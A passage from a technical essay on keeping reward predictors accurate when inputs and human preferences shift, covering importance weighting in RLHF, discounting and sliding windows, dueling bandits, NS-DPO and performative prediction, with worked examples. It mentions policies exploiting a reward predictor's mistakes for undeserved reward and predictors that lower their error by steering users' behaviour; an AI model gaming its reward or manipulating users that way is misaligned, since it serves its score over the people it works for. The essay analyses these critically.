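ignoring logarithmic factors. N₀ is the number of original labels and V is the total distance the input distribution has moved. The second term shrinks over time as long as V grows more slowly than T. The first doesn't, because unlabelled requests can't make up for a shortage of labels.

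The experiments mixed two fixed distributions in changing proportions over 10,000 rounds. On the Breast dataset, a classifier that never adapted misclassified 10.3% of inputs when the mix changed slowly and 11.7% when it flipped at random. Accous reduced these error rates to 4.6% and 3.9%. A simpler version that always used the whole history did better than Accous under slow change (3.6%) but worse under random flips (5.3%). These are classification tasks with artificial shifts. The theory also assumes that P(y|x) stays fixed and that the true ratio has an upper limit, and people adapting to a product may break both assumptions.

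### Reweighting when the policy has moved

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) is the main attempt to use importance weights on a reward predictor for language models. It addresses a shift that the policy itself causes. As RLHF moves the model away from the early version whose answers people compared, the predictor's score keeps rising, but at some point people stop finding the answers any better. The paper treats this problem, known as overoptimization, as covariate shift.

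Let π¹ be the early policy and πⁱ the current one. Let θ° be the predictor that fits best on answers from π¹, and θ* the one that fits best on answers from πⁱ. As the number of labels on π¹'s answers grows, ordinary training approaches θ°. By definition, θ° can't do better than θ* on πⁱ's answers, and it will generally do worse if no available predictor matches human judgment exactly. More labels on π¹'s answers don't close this gap, so statisticians call the estimate inconsistent. The policy trained on it may not approach the best one either.

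The correction is to weight each comparison. If s is the prompt, a₁ the answer that the person chose and a₂ the one they rejected, then

w = [πⁱ(a₁|s) πⁱ(a₂|s)] / [π¹(a₁|s) π¹(a₂|s)]

The full ratio also contains the probability of the prompt and the probability that a person prefers a₁, but both cancel because Ackermann and colleagues assume that neither has changed. The rest is easy to calculate because a language model assigns a probability to any text. That probability is always above zero, so the ratio is always defined.

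Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted predictor's loss exceeds that of θ* by no more than

4W · R_N + W · C · √((2/N) ln(2/δ))

where N is the number of labels, C the largest possible loss, W the largest possible weight, and R_N a measure of how easily the predictor can fit random noise. Both terms shrink to zero as N grows, which is why the weighted estimate is consistent. But both are multiplied by W, and for whole texts W can be enormous. If the current policy makes each word-piece just 10% more probable than the early one did, two answers of 50 pieces each have a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. With the 278,496 comparisons used in the experiments and δ = 0.05, the second term alone would then be about 71 times the largest possible loss. The guarantee is correct, but at that size it rules nothing out.

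Retraining the predictor after every policy update would take too long, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages. They train the policy for a while, refit the predictor to the same comparisons with new weights, and then resume training the policy. They also change the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting model, so that each stage penalizes distance from the policy at the end of the previous stage.

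The method works well on a small problem with two-dimensional actions, where the predictor has only four hidden units and can't represent the bumpy true reward. The weights were not flattened in this test. After three stages, the policy was close to optimal, while the usual method stagnated.

In the language-model experiments, a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters, instead of human judges, labelled the comparisons and graded the final policy. The main task was summarising Reddit posts, and the win rate is how often the gold model scored a policy's summary higher than the dataset's reference summary. With Pythia 1B, standard training with PPO (proximal policy optimization) reached a win rate of 62.9% and the three-stage method reached 73.6%, averaged over three runs. The three-stage method also did better with larger models, raising the win rate from 64.9% to 79.8% for Pythia 6.9B.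 The gain was smaller for chatbot answers, where Qwen 2.5 1.5B improved from 66.1% to 69.5%.

### Did the weights produce the improvement?

The language-model experiments by Ackermann and colleagues probably kept little of the correction that the theory calls for. All of them used relative weights with a maximum of 10, then raised those weights to the power of 0.001. Since 10^0.001 ≈ 1.0023, no comparison could count for more than 0.23% above the standard weight. A pair of answers that had become a million times less probable still had a weight of about 0.986. Probabilities of long texts can differ by far more than a factor of a million, so some weights may have been noticeably lower.

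Ackermann and colleagues explain the exponent as roughly taking the geometric mean of the ratios for individual word-pieces. For two answers of 106 pieces each, the exact mean would be an exponent of 1/212, or about 0.005, so their setting reweights even less than that. Larger exponents didn't clearly help. In single runs without the cap, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO.

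They also tested parts of the method separately, again with one run each.

| Version, Pythia 1B summaries | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the optimiser and value network | 60.0% |
| PPO, measuring the penalty from the latest stage | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the penalty's reference point while keeping the original predictor accounts for 7.9 points of the 12.1-point gap between PPO and the full method. Weakening the original penalty also helped PPO but didn't match the full method. The other 4.2 points are hard to interpret because PPO's results had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across runs in the main experiment.

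Even if those 4.2 points are real, the weights may not have caused them. The full method trains a new predictor at each stage, and a new predictor may make different mistakes from the old one, even when trained on the same labels. A policy that had learned to exploit the first predictor's mistakes would then lose some of its undeserved reward. The study lacks a comparison with a version that retrains the predictor at each stage with equal weights. Without it, the study is good evidence for the whole procedure and for moving the penalty, but weak evidence that importance weighting repairs reward predictors for language models.

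It also doesn't show anything about people adapting. The prompts came from a fixed dataset and the gold model's judgments never changed, so the policy caused all of the shift.

### What changes when people cause the shift

For a language model, the weight for the whole input splits into a part for the prompt and a part for the answers:

w = [P_new(prompt) / P_old(prompt)] × [π_new(answers | prompt) / π_old(answers | prompt)]

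Ackermann and colleagues set the prompt part to 1, but *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) keeps both the prompt and policy parts. It bounds the error in a policy's predicted reward using the predictor's error on its training data and a coefficient that measures how far the inputs have shifted. That coefficient is at most the product of a prompt coefficient and a policy coefficient, so changes by users and by the policy can compound.

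As with the music service, a company can calculate the policy part of each weight if it kept the model that wrote the old answers, but it has to estimate the prompt part from new requests. If people are reacting to a launch, those requests arrive only after it, so the weights will be least reliable in the first days after the launch.

Some new requests may also have no counterpart in the old data, as when a chatbot that handled only text starts accepting photographs. The effective sample size can fail to show this. Suppose 60% of new requests include a photograph and the rest have the same mix of lengths as before. Each old label then has a weight of 0.4, and because the weights are all equal, the effective sample size is still 1,000. The average weight does show the problem, because it should be 1, and 0.4 means that the old data cover only 40% of the new requests. A developer who rescales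 the weights to average 1, as many programs do, removes the only sign of it. For the other 60%, the developer can either trust the predictor's extrapolation or gather new labels.

Weighting also can't repair feedback whose meaning has changed. In Cen and colleagues' music experiment, the songs were random for everyone, so the correct weight for every song was 1. Yet people told about likes rated far more songs than people told about listening time. Because the weights were all 1, reweighting a predictor trained on one group for use with the other would not change it.

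When requests and judgments change together, weighting can make matters worse. In the example of short and long requests, suppose people now write long requests because they want to specify exactly what they need, and they prefer the detailed answer only 40% of the time instead of 80%. The correct overall preference is then 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.36. The unweighted predictor's 0.40 is close by luck, but the weighted predictor's 0.60 is far off because weighting tripled the influence of the labels for long requests, which are the most out of date.

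As with the bank that recorded its interest rates, adding detail to the inputs can turn an apparent change in P(y|x) into a change in the mix of inputs, which weighting can handle. For Copilot, the useful detail might be whether a user is new. But each added detail makes the ratio harder to estimate and leaves more combinations with few or no old examples. Unlabelled data can't confirm that the developer has recorded enough detail, because that depends on whether people still give the same feedback on the same inputs. A small batch of new labels on familiar requests would test this directly.

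## How can a predictor follow preferences that drift over time?

When people come to judge the same answers differently, their old labels go out of date, and importance weights can't correct them. The developer has to decide how far back to trust the data. The usual methods rely on timestamped labels and on the assumption that recent ones describe the present better than old ones.

### How many recent labels to keep

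A sliding window keeps the latest n labels and ignores the rest. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people currently prefer a detailed answer to a brief one. The true rate is near 50%, so each label has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the rate rises by 0.001 with every new label. The average of the latest n labels then has a variance of 0.25/n. It is also out of date, because those labels are about n/2 labels old on average, and the rate has moved by about 0.0005n in that time. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of this bias:

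MSE(n) ≈ 0.25/n + (0.0005n)²

With 20 labels, the typical error (the square root of the MSE) is 11 percentage points, nearly all of it from noise. With 300 labels, it is 15 points, nearly all of it from old data. Setting the derivative of the MSE to zero gives n³ = 500,000, so the best window is about 79 labels, with a typical error of 6.9 points.

For a drift of d per label, the best window is (0.5/d²)^(1/3). Doubling the drift shortens it from 79 labels to 50.

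| Drift per label | Best window | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 126 labels | 5.5 points |
| 0.001 | 79 labels | 6.9 points |
| 0.002 | 50 labels | 8.7 points |

Keeping more old data can't reduce the error below these values, but collecting labels faster can, because people change less between labels. The typical error shrinks with the cube root of the drift per label, so halving the error takes eight times as many labels a day.

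Exponential discounting gradually reduces a label's weight as it ages, instead of dropping it at a cutoff. A label that is k labels old gets the weight γ^k, with γ a little below 1. A long stream of labels weighted this way has an effective sample size of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) equally weighted labels. For γ = 0.975, that is 79 labels with an average age of 39 labels. Both numbers are almost the same as for the best window, so the error under steady drift is too.

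After a sudden change, discounting reduces the influence of old labels faster at first, but the window removes them completely. Forty labels after the change, old labels make up about half of the 79-label window, compared with 36% of the weight under discounting. After 79 labels, the window contains no old labels, but they still have 14% of the weight under discounting. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes the window as an extreme discount, of 100% beyond a certain age, and notes that the developer doesn't have to store older data.

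### A moving best answer

A deployed system must also choose what to show people, and it learns only from their reactions to what it showed. Researchers call this a bandit problem. In a dueling bandit, the system shows a person two of K options in each round and the person picks the better one, as in RLHF. P_t(a, b) is the probability that people prefer a to b in round t. Most work on dueling bandits assumes that one option, the Condorcet winner, beats every other option more than half the time.

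Regret measures how much worse the system's choices were than some benchmark option i. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, define the regret from showing a and b in round t as

r_t = ½ [P_t(i, a) + P_t(i, b) − 1]

Static regret uses the same benchmark i in every round, chosen with hindsight. Dynamic regret lets i change with people's preferences. Suppose listeners prefer jazz to rock 70% of the time for 500 rounds, then the reverse for another 500, and the service plays only jazz throughout. Compared with always playing rock, the service gains 0.2 per round in the first half and loses 0.2 per round in the second, so its static regret is zero. Its dynamic regret is 500 × 0.2 = 100, because the service never switched to rock. This is why *ANACONDA* (2022), another paper on dueling bandits, calls regret against a fixed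 benchmark meaningless once preferences change.

Saha and Gupta's algorithm has two players, each of which picks one of the options and is rewarded when its option wins. Each player gives more weight to options that have won. After each round it also adds a small share of the total weight to every option, so that an option that has lost for a long time can recover quickly. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the dynamic regret over T rounds is at most of the order of

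√(SKT) for S abrupt changes, or V^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3) for gradual change

where V adds up the largest change in any P_t(a, b) from each round to the next. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on these rates. The first bound requires knowing S in advance, and without that knowledge their bound grows in proportion to S instead of its square root.

Dividing the second bound by T gives an average regret of (VK/T)^(1/3) per round. Under steady drift, V/T is constant, so the average doesn't shrink as the system runs longer. It grows with the cube root of the drift, as the error does in the window example.

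### Detecting a change and starting again

Windows and discounts discard or down-weight old data at the same rate whether or not preferences have changed. The alternative is to keep all the data until they show a change, then start again. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) proposes Monitored Dueling Bandits, which works with any algorithm designed for fixed preferences. It uses a set fraction of rounds to try every pair of options in turn. For each pair, it counts one option's wins in the first and second halves of a window of recent results, and restarts the algorithm if the two counts differ by more than a threshold.

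Suppose the window holds 100 comparisons of one pair. If people are evenly split and nothing changes, the difference in wins between the two halves has a standard deviation of 5, so a threshold of 15 would seldom cause a false alarm on any one check. If the win rate jumps from 30% to 70%, the expected difference reaches 20 wins after 50 new comparisons, which is usually enough to trigger a restart. But a steady drift of 0.001 per comparison produces an expected difference of only 2.5 wins. The detector would probably miss this drift even after the rate had moved a long way, because it uses only the last 100 comparisons.

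Monitoring also takes time. Ten options make 45 pairs, so if the method uses a tenth of its rounds for monitoring, it takes 22,500 rounds to collect 50 new results on every pair. A reward predictor can avoid some of this delay, because one model covers all the pairs and its developer can track its overall error on fresh labels.

Kolpaczki and colleagues have a second method for services where only the better of the two options matters, such as a chatbot that shows two answers and lets the user keep one. The method compares the current favourite with a challenger until one of them reaches a set number of wins. That number rises as the favourite keeps winning, which helps protect it from being replaced by chance, and returns to its starting value when the favourite loses. The method can be used without knowing in advance how many times preferences will change or how long it will run.

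An algorithm that does very well when preferences are stable must do badly when they change. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008), which analyses discounting and sliding windows for ordinary bandits, proves that if an algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically when nothing changes, its regret must be of at least the order of T/log T when something does. Such an algorithm almost stops trying the options that look worse, so it is slow to detect when one of them improves. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) shows that a standard sliding-window algorithm can't achieve the best possible growth in regret with any window length, even if there is at most one change. Shortening the window removes misleading data sooner after a change but also discards more useful data.

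### Discounting old comparisons in a language model

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply discounting to language models. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method by Rafailov and colleagues that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward predictor. If ordinary RLHF worked perfectly with reward r and a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting model π_ref, the resulting policy would be

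π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(r(s, a)/λ) / Z(s)

where s is the prompt, a the answer, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r gives

r(s, a) = λ log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] + λ log Z(s)

Any policy therefore has an implicit reward, which is high for answers that it has made more probable than the starting model did. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z(s) cancels because both answers have the same prompt. For a chosen answer a₁ and a rejected answer a₂, the DPO loss is −log σ(h), with

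h = λ log [π(a₁|s) / π_ref(a₁|s)] − λ log [π(a₂|s) / π_ref(a₂|s)]

If λ = 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of a₁ and halved that of a₂, then h = 0.1 × log 4 ≈ 0.14, and the policy implies a 53% chance that a person picks a₁.

Non-Stationary DPO (NS-DPO) multiplies the loss on each comparison by γ^(T−t−1), where t is the comparison's date and T is the present. With γ = 0.95 and 100 dates, the newest comparisons have a weight of 1 and the oldest have a weight of about 0.006. Son and colleagues first write the discounted loss for an explicit reward, so it works just as well for training a separate predictor.

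Their drift model is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward, r(s, a, t), that depends on time. The reward can change gradually or suddenly, as long as its parameters θ_t move a total distance of no more than a known budget B:

Σ_t ‖θ_{t+1} − θ_t‖ ≤ B

They measure regret only at time T, as the gap in true reward between the best policy for current preferences and the trained one. For policies with d parameters that are linear before the final conversion to probabilities, and data that cover the relevant answers and all the dates, the regret from n comparisons is at most of the order of

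d · B^(1/2) · n^(−1/4)

leaving out logarithmic factors, if γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)). Comparable bounds for fixed preferences shrink as n^(−1/2), so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data under drift instead of 4. The budget also has to grow more slowly than the square root of n. If preferences drift at a constant rate while data accumulate, B grows in proportion to n and the bound gets worse with time.

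The first experiment used an artificial problem with eight parameters, 16 possible answers and 20 comparisons at each of 100 dates. The true parameters were fixed for the first third of the dates, rotated to a new setting during the second, and stayed there for the last. They moved about 3.1 in total, for which the theory gives a recommended γ of about 0.94. NS-DPO predicted over 80% of the current preferences correctly for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, while ordinary DPO did worst. A sliding window of 33 dates, which matches the last stable period, reached similar accuracy but took more training steps, and longer windows did worse.

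The other experiments used Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, fine-tuned on three datasets with simulated drift. Accuracy is the share of current preferences that the implicit reward predicts correctly.

| Comparisons | Old preferences | New preferences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey questions on global issues | US respondents | Germany, Japan or Brazil | NS-DPO above 60%, DPO about 55% |
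| UltraFeedback, general chatbot answers | One reward model (PairRM) | Another (ArmoRM) | NS-DPO above 50% in every test |
| Answers to risky requests | A helpfulness score | A safety score | NS-DPO over 10 points better under gradual change |

Putting the date in the prompt, without discounting, didn't help much. When preferences changed suddenly, NS-DPO's lead grew to as much as 20 points if the change was late and affected most of the comparisons. In the hardest UltraFeedback test, only the last 20 of 100 dates had the new preferences, so DPO learned mainly from the old ones, whereas NS-DPO with γ = 0.95 gave those 20 dates about 65% of the total weight. NS-DPO also matched DPO when preferences didn't change, although the discount reduced the effective number of comparisons from 10,000 to about 3,900.

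These results show that discounting works when the drift is large and the discount suits it. But for the safety data, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the change, which gave nearly all earlier comparisons less than 1% of the newest one's weight. A company wouldn't usually know that date. The artificial problem was also stable for its last third, and no real person changed their mind in any of the experiments.

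### Real change or noise?

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a company may also find it hard to tell whether preferences have changed at all. The researchers asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session. On average, 6–20% of people's answers to a repeated question differed from their own most common answer, and this share was higher for harder questions.

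Random errors would produce the same figure without any change in preferences. In that case, discounting does harm by discarding good labels. A developer using γ = 0.95 per label never has more than about 39 effective labels, even after collecting a million.

The team therefore also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12), which constant noise wouldn't explain. The 153 people with both unstable answers and unstable models were the hardest to predict, and predictors trained on their individual answers had an error rate 16 points higher than predictors for the most stable group. In three of four tests, the error also grew with the number of questions since training. Some of this follows from how the researchers formed the groups, since people whose fitted models change between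 sessions are bound to be harder to predict in later sessions.

Even when a change is real, the right response depends on its cause. Many people in the stable groups relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better, or they may have been tired, which would make their earlier ones better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and should also ask people for their reasons.

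Labels can also mislead a predictor when they are collected too early. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that people usually judge an answer as soon as they read it, before they have acted on it. Someone may approve of a chatbot's travel plan in the morning and regret it by evening. A predictor trained on the morning's ratings would be wrong about the plan even if the person's tastes never changed.

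### Tracking individual users

Over longer periods, individual users' writing does change. In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared texts by the same person using cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two texts are. For Amazon reviews, the average fell steadily from 0.49 for reviews less than a week apart to 0.44 for those more than two years apart. For scientific abstracts, it fell from 0.42 within a year to 0.36 after more than ten years.

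They also gave a language model some of a person's past texts and measured how well it predicted new ones. Here are the prediction losses, where lower is better.

| Texts given to the model | Amazon reviews | Abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| The person's most recent | 2.451 | 1.993 |
| The person's, from a random earlier period | 2.474 | 2.041 |
| The person's oldest | 2.497 | 2.054 |
| None | 2.523 | 2.046 |

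A reviewer's oldest texts gave about a third of the benefit of the most recent ones, but using a scientist's oldest abstracts was slightly worse than using none. How quickly a predictor should discount old data therefore depends on the task. People also review different products and study different subjects over the years (covariate shift), so these results don't show that anyone's preferences changed.

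WASP gives each user a small set of extra model weights and updates them as new texts arrive. One version uses a form of change detection, updating the weights only when the personalised model's predictions become bad enough compared with the general model's. This cut the number of updates to 36% for reviews and 26% for abstracts, while keeping about 94% of the improvement in word overlap with what the person wrote.

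Another drawback of discounting for individuals is that it reduces the influence of all old data at the same rate. Xie and colleagues tested WASP on simulated film fans who reversed their opinion of some genres and didn't mention others. WASP predicted the reversed opinions correctly every time and the unmentioned ones 99.7% of the time. A method that processed the new ratings separately and then merged them with the old state was right 33% and 90% of the time, respectively. However, the simulated users stated their reversals explicitly, which real users rarely do.

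By late 2026, other successors to NS-DPO were also designed to forget selectively. Xie and colleagues list methods that edit only part of a model or retrain on selected new data while keeping some old examples. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, argues that the main difficulty is conflict between old and new preferences. An outdated fact is wrong, but an older preference may be a safety rule that a few months of new ratings shouldn't override, and a single discount rate can't separate such rules from preferences that should be forgotten.

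### Learning a person's preferences from a few examples

Another approach is to treat someone whose preferences have changed as a new person. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a transformer on comparisons from many people. The model can then predict a new person's next choice from a few of their comparisons, without further training. For a person whose preferences drift, the examples could be their most recent choices, although the developer would still have to decide how many to include, as with a sliding window.

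Sun and colleagues prove that this can fail if the examples contain only choices, even with unlimited examples. Let φ be the difference in features between two answers, θ the person's preferences, and φᵀθ the resulting difference in reward. The proof covers a simple transformer with one layer, which summarises a person by averaging their choices (+1 or −1) multiplied by φ. With many examples this average approaches

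μ(θ) = E[tanh(φᵀθ/2) φ]

The transformer then estimates θ by applying the same linear transformation to everyone's μ. But tanh flattens out, so strong preferences of different strengths give similar values of μ. With a single feature that is always +1 or −1, a person with θ = 1 has μ = 0.46 and a person with θ = 4 has μ = 0.96. Multiplying by 2.16 is right for the first person but gives the second an estimate of 2.1 instead of 4. The transformer would then predict that the second person picks their preferred option 89% of the time instead of 98%.

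Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard psychological model of decisions, where evidence builds up at random until it reaches a limit, the average choice z and the average response time t satisfy

φᵀθ = ½ · E[z] / E[t]

This ratio doesn't flatten out, so a linear transformation can recover θ. The proof requires many people with the same preferences, so that their choices and response times on each question average out.

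| Accuracy | Choices only | With response times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, familiar kind of person (GPT-2) | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Simulated, new kind of person (GPT-2) | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Real food choices, people in training groups | 67.5% | 71.0% |
| Real food choices, new people | 63.1% | 70.5% |

The food data came from 42 people, and the figures are for 16 examples per prediction. With four examples, response times raised accuracy for new people from 58.1% to 60.5%. Response times may be less useful for a chatbot, where a person could be slow to choose because an answer was long or a phone call interrupted them.

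The proof shows that a simple transformer can't recover θ for everyone from binary choices, but it doesn't establish that this is a fundamental limit of binary choices, as the paper claims. In the Bradley-Terry model, how often someone picks an option depends on how strongly they prefer it, so ordinary logistic regression can recover θ from enough varied choices. The person with θ = 4 picks their preferred option 98.2% of the time, and applying the inverse of σ to that rate gives 4. The GPT-2 results suggest that a larger transformer may also struggle with people unlike those in its training data.

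### When each update causes the next change

All these methods assume that drift is exogenous, meaning that something other than the predictor causes it, such as a change of season. A predictor trained on a sliding window lags behind current preferences by about half the window's length, and when drift is exogenous, a developer can reduce this lag by collecting labels and updating the predictor more often. But if people react to each new version, updating more often can also make their preferences change more often.

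If every update moves the win rate by five points, a developer who estimates the rate under the current version and then deploys a new predictor will be off by five points as soon as people react. More labels from the current version don't help, because they all describe how people reacted to that version. Low dynamic regret doesn't show that the updates were wise, either. Dynamic regret compares each choice with the best one for the preferences people had at that moment, and doesn't account for what they would have preferred if the system had acted differently.

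## Does retraining settle down when people react to each new predictor?

If people react less to a small update than to a large one, each round of retraining would change the predictor less than the round before. Retraining could then still settle on a predictor that is accurate about the behaviour it causes.

Long before machine learning, economists debated whether such a prediction can exist. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast invalidates itself because people act on it. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. If we plot the outcome against the forecast, with both between 0 and 1, we get an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side. The curve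 has to touch the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. This argument doesn't show how to find that forecast, or whether it is a good one to publish.

### A predictor that fits its own data

Perdomo and colleagues asked the same question about machine-learning models. Write z = (x, y) for an input and its feedback, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss of predictor θ on that example. The distribution map D(θ) gives the data that follow the deployment of θ, and in the basic theory it depends only on θ, whatever the developer deployed before. The performative risk of a predictor is its average loss on the data that it produces:

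PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)} ℓ(z; θ)

Ordinary training can't minimise this, because changing θ changes the data as well as the loss. Retraining instead takes the latest data as given:

θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(z; θ)

A predictor is performatively stable if retraining on data gathered under it returns the same predictor. A developer can test for stability by doing that retraining. A predictor is performatively optimal if no other predictor has a lower performative risk. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that optimality is harder to test because the developer would need to know how people would react to every alternative.

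Suppose a video site predicts the probability θ that a visitor will click on a certain video, and displays the video more prominently when θ is high. Visitors then click with probability 0.2 + 0.4θ. With squared loss, (y − θ)², the best prediction for a batch of data is the click rate in that batch. If the site starts by predicting 0.8, the click rate is 0.52, so it predicts 0.52 after retraining, and the process repeats.

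| Prediction | Click rate it produces | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.328 |
| 0.52 | 0.408 | 0.254 |
| 0.408 | 0.363 | 0.233 |
| 0.363 | 0.345 | 0.226 |
| 1/3 (stable) | 1/3 | 0.222 |
| 0 (optimal) | 0.2 | 0.200 |

Retraining converges to a prediction of 1/3, which equals the resulting click rate. A prediction of 0 has the lowest loss, even though it is wrong because a fifth of visitors would still click.

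### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if people's reactions are weak enough compared with the curvature of the loss. They measure the strength of the reaction by the sensitivity ε, the smallest number for which

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε ‖θ − θ′‖

for every pair of predictors. W is the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. In the click example, raising the prediction by 0.1 turns another 4% of visitors into clickers, so ε = 0.4.

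The theorem also needs two properties of the loss. It must be strongly convex with some constant m, which means that its gradient changes by at least m for each unit that θ moves. It must also be smooth with some constant L, so that the gradient changes by at most L for each unit that θ or the data move. If ε < m/L, there is exactly one stable predictor, θ_PS, and

‖θ_t − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εL/m)^t ‖θ_0 − θ_PS‖

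In the proof, two predictors start one unit apart, and the data they produce are at most ε apart. Because the loss is smooth, this difference changes the average gradient by at most εL. Because the loss is also strongly convex, that change moves the minimum by at most εL/m, so the two predictors are at most εL/m apart after retraining. If εL/m is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two predictors closer together, so they all converge to a single predictor that retraining doesn't change.

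For squared loss, m and L are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In the click example, the distance to the stable prediction shrinks to 40% of its previous size each round, from 0.467 to 0.187, then 0.075, then 0.030.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any of the conditions is missing. Without strong convexity, it can fail however weakly people react. For example, the loss could be yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and people could respond with y = εθ. If θ starts slightly positive, then y is positive, and retraining sets θ to −1 to minimise the loss. That makes y negative, so the next retraining sets θ to 1, and θ keeps alternating between −1 and 1.

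The theorem requires a strongly convex loss. The log loss of the Bradley-Terry model is convex, but it isn't strongly convex unless the developer adds a penalty on large parameters. For a large neural network, the loss isn't even convex in the parameters. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the reward predictors that companies use for language models, although retraining them could still settle down.

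The theorem also assumes that the developer sees all of D(θ). In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) consider a decision-maker who learns outcomes only for the cases it accepts, such as a bank that observes repayment only from people who received loans. They show that retraining on those cases alone can undermine convergence to a stable model. Similarly, a music service gets likes only for the songs it plays.

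### Low error can come from changing people

The click example has a simple formula for performative risk. Substituting the click rate into the average loss gives

PR(θ) = 0.2 + 0.2θ²

which is lowest at θ = 0. Squared loss has two parts, the natural variation in clicks and the squared gap between the click rate and the prediction. At the stable prediction the gap is zero, but with one visitor in three clicking, the variation is 0.222. Predicting 0 leaves a squared gap of 0.04, but the less prominent display reduces the click rate to 20% and the variation to 0.16. The prediction is less accurate on average, and people have become easier to predict.

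Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these effects by splitting the performative risk of a new predictor θ, where φ is the current one:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of θ on the data that φ produces. They call improvement in this part learning, and improvement in the bracket steering. Steering here means that the site changes people's behaviour, unlike in the music experiment, where people steered the site. If the video site moves from 1/3 to 0, its loss on existing data rises from 0.222 to 0.333, so this step involves no learning. The change in visitors' behaviour then lowers the loss by 0.133, which is more than the initial rise.

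Perdomo and colleagues proved that if the loss changes by at most K for each unit change in the data, a stable predictor's parameters are at most 2Kε/m from those of an optimal one. For clicks, K = 1, so the bound is 0.4, and the true distance is 1/3. But a predictor close to the optimal one can still perform poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives cases where the stable predictor has the highest performative risk of all. This can happen when ε lies between m/(2L) and m/L, a range where retraining still converges.

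Such a case arises if the site's visitors are slightly more responsive and click with probability 0.2 + 0.6θ. Retraining then converges to 0.5, and the performative risk is 0.2 + 0.2θ − 0.2θ². The risk is 0.25 at the stable prediction, which is the highest for any prediction, and 0.2 at both 0 and 1. The site would have a lower error if it hid the video and predicted that nobody would click, or promoted it heavily and predicted that everybody would. It would never see this in its data, because at 0.5 the click rate matches the prediction exactly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable predictors to echo chambers for this reason.

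None of these losses depends on whether visitors like the video, so the prediction error is the same whether hiding it deprives them of something good or spares them clickbait. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence people, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. A company that judges its reward predictor only by how well it forecasts feedback can therefore get a better score while serving its users worse. Choosing the optimal predictor instead of the stable one doesn't solve this, and in the click example it makes the steering more deliberate.

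### Outside drift on top of people's reactions

People's behaviour also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the predictor. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine both causes in one model. At time t, the data after deploying θ follow

D_t(θ) = (1 − a_t) D(θ) + a_t P_t

where P_t is a distribution that the predictor doesn't affect, and a_t is its share of the data. The condition for retraining to work becomes

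ε < m / ((1 − a_min) L)

where a_min is the smallest value of a_t. This is weaker than the original condition, because part of the data no longer reacts.

Suppose a video site predicts watch time, and viewers who use its rankings watch for 1 + 1.2θ minutes when it predicts θ. Here ε = 1.2, and retraining never settles. Starting from 5 minutes, the predictions are 7, 9.4, 12.3 and so on. Suppose instead that a quarter of the viewers arrive through links from friends, never see the rankings, and watch for 3 minutes on average. The retrained prediction is then 0.75 × (1 + 1.2θ) + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 + 0.9θ, and repeated retraining converges to 15 minutes.

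Convergence is slow, taking about 22 rounds to remove 90% of the initial error. If viewers from links start watching for 4 minutes instead of 3, the stable prediction rises by two and a half minutes, whereas the overall average would rise by only 15 seconds if nobody reacted to the predictions. Strong feedback can therefore make a small outside change look like a large shift in what people want.

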